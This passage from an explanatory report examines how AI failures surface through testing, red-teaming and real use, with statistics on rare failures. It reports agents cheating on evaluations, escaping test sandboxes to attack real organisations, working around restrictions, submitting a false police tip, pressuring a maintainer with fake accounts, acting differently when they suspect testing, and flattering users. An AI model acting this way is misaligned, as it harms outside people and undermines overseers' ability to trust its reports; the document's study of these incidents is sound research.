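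The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

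The margin for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. The averages don't show whether an agent cheats every time in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them.

The rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, and auditors checked all 1,518 transcripts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more when told not to. Earlier audits of similar tasks found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. So a figure such as Astra's 0.8% is specific to Gray Swan's scenarios and prompts, and an employer's own tasks could produce a very different rate.

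Cheating distorts measurements of ability as well. Under the ordinary prompt, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In July 2026, cheating went beyond the test when OpenAI agents escaped a closed cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

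Gray Swan pays for its public tests under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Publishing the results for every model and environment lets outsiders look for favouritism, though they can't rerun private scenarios.

### Red-teaming as reassurance

A company can say that it red-teamed a model without saying what the team looked for or how thoroughly. Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that calms regulators without making anyone safer. They found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting it. The organisers of only three of the six exercises they reviewed published examples of the harmful behaviour found. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should take part, what to test or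 how to handle the findings.

Microsoft's account of red-teaming 100 products was partly an answer to such doubts. It offers case studies and practical lessons from tests of whole systems, which is more than most companies had disclosed. Still, a company's account of its own work can't show how much its testers missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends the practice as one small part of a larger set of tools, but criticizes current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

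Feffer and colleagues don't oppose red-teaming, and they accept that companies may use it well in private. Some secrecy is also justified, because a detailed report on a dangerous failure could help someone reproduce it. The paper's evidence comes from public disclosures up to early 2024, and Gray Swan has since published the number of attempts and success rates from its contests. But in September 2026 Cotra still complained that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check.

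The criticism is strongest when a company offers the exercise as proof of safety. Finding and fixing a failure is a gain, whatever the company's motives. To judge how reassuring a clean result is, a reader needs to know which version the team tested, who the testers were, how long they had, how many attempts they made and which failures remain unfixed. A company can publish all of that without explaining how to cause the failures.

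## What comes to light after release

Once a company releases a model, millions of people give it tasks that no tester thought of. Some of the resulting failures are recorded where others can study them.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Testers know both figures because they log every run. Records of everyday use miss some of the failures and rarely include the number of uses.

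| Record | Who keeps it | What is missing | How soon a failure shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of conversations | The company running the model | Whether the answers were right | Days if staff know what to look for, otherwise months or never |
| User reports | The company, from ratings and complaints | Failures that users didn't notice, and most successes | Hours or days for an obvious fault |
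| Incident databases | Researchers, companies and public bodies, mostly from published reports | Unpublished failures and all successes | After somebody publishes a report |
| Court records | Judges | Errors nobody caught, and the number of filings written with AI | Often months after the filing |
| Trial deployments | The organisers | Other settings | During the trial, if somebody is watching |

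### Searching conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and business plans, so a company can't simply have its staff read everything. Privacy-preserving analysis lets staff see patterns across conversations without reading them. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. The system drops groups that come from too few people, and staff see the rest.

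The company can work out what share of the conversations it analysed are about tax, but not how many of the tax answers were right. To protect privacy, the system drops small groups of conversations, which also hides rare faults. If it drops every group of fewer than 500, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a sample of a million, and staff would never see it as a group.

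Searching for a known kind of failure is easier, but a company can still miss cases in its own records. In summer 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the tests had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

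Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from other tests and from training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a method that misses a third of such incidents would still have about a 20% chance of finding all four.

### The update that flattered users

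On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Results on its standard test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

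Experienced staff also try each new model by hand. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told these testers to look for it. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good quantitative results over these impressions.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings as a measure of success, so it was poorly suited to catching the fault.

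By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the fault quickly partly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and people could recognise it.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also said it would let some users try certain updates early and would list known limitations when announcing even small updates. OpenAI didn't state in its account how sycophantic either version was, so outsiders can't use the account to measure whether later models improved.

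### Invented citations in court

OpenAI could withdraw the update for everyone at once. Some other faults persist for years after they are first reported because avoiding them depends on users. In 2023, a lawyer made headlines by citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Willison (2025) expected at the time that the story would make other lawyers more careful, but admitted two years later that this had been naive.

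*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions on material that AI made up, mostly false citations. It had 129 cases from 12 countries around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, about 17 times as many, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill.

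The count doesn't show that models now invent citations more often. A case usually enters the database only if a lawyer or litigant fails to check a citation, somebody else notices, and the court finds or implies that the party relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database doesn't cover all uses of AI in court filings, so it can't show how many of those uses were free of errors.

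Suppose lawyers file a million documents written with AI, and 1% contain an invented citation that the lawyer missed. If one in five of those errors leads to a recorded decision, the database gains 2,000 cases. It would gain just as many if lawyers and models were ten times as reliable, with an error rate of 0.1%, but lawyers filed ten million documents.

A test with a fixed set of questions gives an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before answering. But these rates aren't the share of court filings that contain an error, because a lawyer who checks the answers will remove many of the errors before a judge sees them.

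Other counts use different definitions. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could. The fault in that case was the officer's request, so even a perfect record of such cases would be little evidence of what the model can't do.

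Courts have lost patience with lawyers who plead ignorance. One US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the invented citations because they were right on the merits. The harm therefore varies a lot from case to case, which a simple count doesn't show.

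### Errors in incident databases

In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases didn't exist but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not determine where the citations came from, since lawyers have to check them either way. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the firm Axis Intelligence still included the case among 48 incidents in its tracker and listed generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, but "unknown" would have been the accurate label.

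Databases that rely on published reports can go out of date when the first report is incomplete. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated 1 September 2026, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, with an AI-written summary. It describes how Claude accessed the systems of three organisations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

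Such databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur. A hospital that plans to use an agent can search them for failures it hadn't considered, and one well-documented case is enough to alert it to a failure. Comparing two companies by their number of entries would be a mistake, because a company with more customers, or one that publishes more of its own failures, will have more entries.

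### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's fullest list of this kind, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on 9 October. It describes four kinds of action by Claude on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
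- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal effects in the real world.

The best-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it had already released, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site had given no description of the killer.

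Claude's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. The people who wrote the list had tried to foresee what could go wrong on a random page, but they evidently didn't think of a murder tip form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, because there was no restriction to work around.

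Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The Philadelphia Police Department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not noticed the tip either, because the website flagged it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips. The filter prevented harm but removed the most likely way for an outsider to discover the mistake.

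Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a check to future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes accidents less likely, but tests without the live web will miss some of the surprises on real websites.

### A shop run for weeks

A company can also give a model a real job on a small scale and watch what happens. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid going bankrupt.

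Claudius, the AI agent that ran a vending business in Anthropic's Project Vend, lost money in the trial's first phase. When Anthropic introduced the second phase, it recalled that employees had talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that Claudius had claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer. Claudius also made up a payment address and gave all its customers steep discounts, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*.

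A test of single conversations could easily miss the main weakness. Suppose the shop buys a drink for $2.40 and sells it for $3. A customer asks politely for 25% off, and the agent agrees. A grader might mark the reply as helpful, but the shop has lost 15 cents. Other customers soon learn to ask too, and the loss becomes obvious only when somebody adds up the accounts.

The trial can't show how common these failures would be elsewhere, because it covered a single shop, and many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed tricking the agent. Customers in an ordinary office might have tried to trick the agent less, or one of them might have cheated it out of something worth more than a tungsten cube.

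For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, according to Allmind's *Project Vend*. It gave Claudius web search and better records of customers and stock, added an AI "chief executive" and another agent to make merchandise, and expanded to three locations. Sourcing and pricing improved, but because Anthropic changed the model, tools and organisation together, it is unclear how much the newer model contributed.

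Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of entire shops and cafés. Trials like these reveal faults that take weeks to develop, but, like trials with users, they produce results that lag behind the newest models.

### Replaying an incident

Investigators can learn more from an incident if they can reproduce it under controlled conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after its own cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. It had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the tests. The institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

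Because these incidents occurred during a test, the number of runs without a failure is known. Mythos 5's failure rate on similar runs is probably between 11% and 35%. In the worst incident, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of the test so they could safely vary the conditions. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If that belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. When the researchers asked it directly, Mythos 5 often answered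 that such an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations.

This is good evidence that the model's stated reason was not the main cause. It isn't conclusive, because the copies really were simulations, and the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

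Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could investigate this by removing signs of a test step by step. If attacks became more frequent as the models recognised the test less often, awareness would be the likelier explanation.

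To replay a failure, investigators need a full transcript, access to the same model version and a safe copy of the environment the model was running in. After a failure in ordinary use, outside investigators often have only a screenshot or a court decision, and the company may have withdrawn the model.

### Failures that nobody reports

Testers could have found several of these failures before release if they had thought to look for them. A test for flattery would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, and a test with a mock-up of a police website might have produced a false tip. But testers can't find out in advance what people will use a model for or how they will adapt to it. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Only actual use could show that lawyers would keep submitting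 invented cases after three years of publicity.

Use also exposes failures too rare to show up in tests, but the people who see them may not be able to recognise a pattern. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 answers, someone who asks 20 questions a day will see it about once in 14 years and will probably take it for a one-off.

Many people also can't tell that an answer is wrong, and those who can have little reason to report it. Court filings are unusual because an opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes and a judge writes down the result. No one has that job for a diet plan or an internal memo. This may be one reason invented citations are much better documented than invented figures in business reports.

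An organisation can check a random sample of answers to estimate how many errors its users don't report. Suppose a model gives a company's customers 50,000 answers in a month, and customers complain about 40 errors. Staff check 500 randomly chosen answers and find 10 wrong, or 2%. That suggests about 1,000 errors in total, with a likely range of roughly 550 to 1,800, so customers reported only about one in 25. The sample would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 answers, so the company still needs the complaints.

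## Why limits are found gradually

Testers find some of a model's limits within an hour, while others appear only after months of use by millions of people. Any one of five causes would be enough to slow discovery. Rare failures take many trials to see, and nobody has a complete list of tasks to try. Better prompts and tools bring out abilities that early tests missed. Companies replace their models before anyone has finished testing them, and people need time to learn what a model is good for.

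### Rare failures take many trials

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester tries n requests picked at random. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline case is (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

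highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a model that handles 300 requests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million requests without a failure.

A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 questions (1 − 0.999999^10,000). People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, the same failure could occur about 1,200 times within a day, the number expected in 1.2 billion queries.

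Angell and colleagues looked for rare failures by repeatedly putting 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with the randomness turned off. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge marked the answers, and its mistakes may explain part of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that never got a harmful answer.

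Repeating every question so often is expensive. Angell and colleagues developed a method that gets similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a first round to choose which questions to ask again. Both methods reduce the repetition needed for questions that testers already have. But Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording may be far off for another.

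#### Agents that keep trying

Tests for dangerous abilities often split a long task into stages and start the agent at each one. Even if the agent fails every time, its chance of completing the whole task in real use depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four stages, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each, and it can make 100 attempts, each at a single stage. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about 2% if it can retry the stage it failed.

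*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be concluded when an agent fails every trial in a test, depending on whether failures erase its progress. In the paper's example, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four stages. With that record, one can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only within 10 attempts if they erase none. The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

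### What engineers learned from ordinary software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models. In 1984, Adams published a study of faults in nine large IBM products. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that about a third of these faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see such a fault, but customers with 5,000 machines between them would see it about once a year.

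The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that, in two releases of a commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in parts of the program that then caused almost no trouble in use. Perhaps the testers had checked those parts most thoroughly. A long list of failures from a red team may likewise reflect a thorough search more than a bad model.

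*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed bugs along the way and extrapolated the improvement. For one experimental program, the paper estimates that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

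Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record is worth to someone who knows nothing else about a program. If it has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

T / (T + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Debugging also slows down, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In tests of one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold.

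#### Assumptions that language models break

These calculations make four assumptions that don't fit language models well: that the program stays the same, that the tests resemble real use, that one trial doesn't affect the next, and that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that ordinary software tests expect one fixed output, but a model's output varies. This randomness alone barely affects the rule of three, which is about probabilities. Making the test match real use is harder. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's layout, but not its meaning, changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testers would have to know which layouts people use, and how often.

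They would also need to know the mix of tasks. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of someone's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer about 59% correctly.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes the mix of tasks into account. The method treats tasks as independent, which is reasonable if each one starts in a new chat. According to the paper, it doesn't suit agents or long conversations, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

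Repairing a language model is also riskier than repairing ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a software fix can introduce a worse fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. A programmer who changes one line can work out which parts of the program use it. Further training changes the numbers a model uses to produce every answer, so it can alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users.

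### Nobody has a list of every task

Testers can't estimate a model's failure rate on a task that nobody thought to test. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* compared public benchmarks with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which divides work into 41 general activities. The 2026 study matched 452 benchmarks to 24 of the activities and found none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial.

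Even the covered activities may have had little testing. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two benchmarks, one of them a bar exam. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21, but many are versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model could do well on those and still be bad at comforting a patient.

Benchmarks for agents leave similar gaps. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that these benchmarks together touch 85.4% of the skills in its list but only 56.5% of the areas of work. The missing areas matter if a skill doesn't carry over from one area to another, and the jagged frontier is a reason to expect that it sometimes won't.

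A longer list helps only with tasks that its makers can imagine. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on testing, cites McIntosh and colleagues, who argue that the makers' own knowledge limits what a benchmark can cover. Anthropic's instructions for exploring random web pages, for example, banned several kinds of action but not sending a tip about a murder.

The 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues are a partial answer, because they describe tasks by what they demand instead of listing them one by one. The scales build on an earlier list of 14 general abilities, drawn from research on people, animals and machines. Six levels on each scale give about 100 trillion combinations of demands (6^18), and the researchers rated about 16,000 questions, though most combinations probably never occur in practice. The ratings also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks fairly well, so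 testers don't have to test every combination. But predictions that are right on average can still be wrong about an unusual task that matters to a particular user.

### Abilities that surface after release

A failed test shows only that a model didn't do a task with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. It estimated that to get the same gain through training, a developer would have needed more than 5 times as much computing power for most techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Any further training that a technique required typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

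This still happens. GPT-6 Astra got close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles only with a different connection to the model. A tester who used only the organisers' standard software would have concluded that more than a third of the credit was out of the model's reach.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests can set only a lower bound on ability, partly because a model just above a coarse test's level and one far above it get the same pass. This makes it harder to claim that a model can't do something. A later prompt may show users how to avoid a mistake, but the mistake is still evidence of what the model did under the stated conditions.

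Developers could discover many of these abilities sooner by trying harder to find them before release, for example by training the model further on a few good examples. But they can't try tools that nobody has built yet, and outsiders who use the models for many different purposes will keep thinking of prompts that developers didn't.

### New versions make old results expire

Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its own staff's work in October 2026 and was testing Fable 5.2 a month later. A product may also change while keeping the same name. A study that Zhao cites found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart.

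Results also go out of date when customers start asking for different things, or when testers change how they judge the answers. Zhao recommends listing, with every claim about reliability, the changes that would require a new test. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company accepts a chatbot for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. By the rule of three, that takes about 120 conversations without a serious failure, and a major update requires another 120.

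Old results still have some value. Models mostly lack the same facts, and a new model tends to fail in the same areas as the most similar old one, so testers can look there first. They can also compare the two versions directly. Suppose an old version entered 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and the new version then enters the same total as the old one on each of 3,000 other invoices. The new version can be wrong only where the old one is wrong or where the two differ. The old version's error rate and the rate at which the two differ are each probably below 0.1%, so the new version's error rate is probably below 0.2%. A program can compare the totals, so no accountant has to check the second batch.

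This shortcut works for totals but not for advice or essays, since two good answers may have little in common.

### People learn a tool's limits by using it

In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg used the term "learning by using" for the discovery of facts about a complex product that come out only after long use, however carefully its makers study it beforehand. Airlines, for instance, learned from years of service how often jet engines really needed maintenance. Rosenberg distinguished knowledge that improves a product's design from knowledge that improves how people use the existing design.

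Both developers and users learn about language models through use. OpenAI changed its tests after learning from use that many people wanted deeply personal advice. An accountant may learn to let a model draft letters but to check every figure in them.

Even users who find out which answers were wrong need time to learn from them. Someone who checks 20 answers each working day will see a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 about once every 50 working days. If the company replaces the model every two or three months, the user will see that fault only about once per version, too rarely to recognise a pattern. Airlines could keep an engine type for decades, so they had much longer to learn its faults.

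Habits learned from using a model stay useful longer than facts about one version. A user who has learned to check every citation can keep doing so with the next model. But experience with an old model can make people too cautious. Someone who gave up on a task last year may never find out that the current version does it well.

### Limits and abilities that appear at once

Some limits aren't found gradually. A proof covers every model that fits its assumptions as soon as somebody completes it. Common failures also appear quickly. A fault that affects 5% of requests has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100, if the test includes that kind of request and somebody recognises the fault.

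Abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly as developers build larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted from the smaller models' scores. Its examples include some kinds of arithmetic. If this is common, researchers will learn little about future models from careful study of current ones.

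Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose three successively larger models get each digit of a five-digit sum right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If errors in different digits are independent, the models get the whole answer right 3%, 33% and 77% of the time. Each model looks much better than the last, although the accuracy per digit rose steadily. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

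This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they became good enough at predicting text. The pattern remained when the scoring gave partial credit. A jump in fully correct answers also matters to a customer who needs the whole sum to be right, and partial credit is useful mainly as a warning that the jump is coming.

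The dispute is about how abilities change from one model to the next, not how soon people notice them. People can discover a sudden ability on the day a model is released if a test for it already exists, while an ability that grew smoothly for years can go unnoticed because nobody tested for it.

#### Forecasts and automatic tests

Developers can sometimes predict a large model's abilities before they train it, but they can't always tell in advance which abilities are predictable. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI successfully forecast the model's score on a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. The same report includes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did well.

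Forecasts can also reduce the number of trials needed to find rare failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of queries, which can help developers decide which automated attackers to give more computing time. Angell and colleagues used similar mathematics to predict average and worst-case harm on questions outside their test. Neither method can predict a kind of failure that the testers aren't measuring.

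Automatic tests make the biggest difference to the cost of finding rare failures. If a model's answer costs one cent, three million answers cost $30,000, which a large company can easily afford. But an expert who needs two minutes per answer would take 100,000 hours to check them all. A program could check them much faster, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the company will have to sort through about 3,000 false alarms to look for about three real failures, assuming the model fails once in a million answers.

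Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift in ordinary software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their 1993 paper, they wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt had become whether the test set-up and the judging of answers could be trusted. Models that design their own tests could help with the missing list of tasks, but in METR's trial they didn't produce any useful ones.

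### If models stopped changing

If every company froze its models, new weights would no longer make results outdated, but filter changes and new uses by customers still would. Users would benefit most, since they would have years to learn how one model behaves and could pass on what they learned.

People would keep discovering abilities for some time because they could continue to improve the prompts and tools. They would probably find the easy improvements first, so discoveries should become less frequent.

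Finding rare failures would take as many trials as before, but with a frozen model the trials would finally add up. If the model answered a billion requests a day, it would make a one-in-a-million mistake about a thousand times daily. People would still have to notice and report the mistake, which would be the hard part. Even a long good record would not guarantee against a serious failure. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

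The problem of having no complete list of tasks would shrink the least, because people would keep finding new things to ask of the same model that no earlier test had covered.

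## What is forecast for 2035

Forecasts for 2035 mostly describe how AI will affect people, not whether people will know its limits. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports the views of 301 technology experts, collected for Elon University between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these experts, 61% expected deep or fundamental change in human abilities and behaviour by 2035. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 2,000 people, who were not a random sample, so the percentage describes only those who replied.

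The experts rated the likely effect on 12 human traits, such as empathy and curiosity. Half expected people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts to change mostly for the worse, and 21% expected them to change mostly for the better. If the pessimists are right, fewer people will be willing to check a model's work carefully.

Nearly 200 of the experts also wrote essays. Cerf (2025), who co-invented the Internet Protocol and works at Google, wrote that the main question is whether people will understand the mechanisms behind model outputs well enough to limit harmful behaviour. This is a stricter standard than knowing a model's limits, because a company can know how often a model misreads invoices without knowing why. Cerf also expected that people would trust models too much because they are easy to use, and that AI tools would need to keep audit trails so that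 people could find out what went wrong.

Marjory Blumenthal, a policy researcher at RAND, was more optimistic, predicting in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part II* that in ten years "both failed and successful applications will be countable" and that people would recognise the known dangers more widely. But a count of applications is only a rough guide to what models can do. A hospital may drop a chatbot because it costs too much, and a popular product may have a serious fault nobody has noticed.

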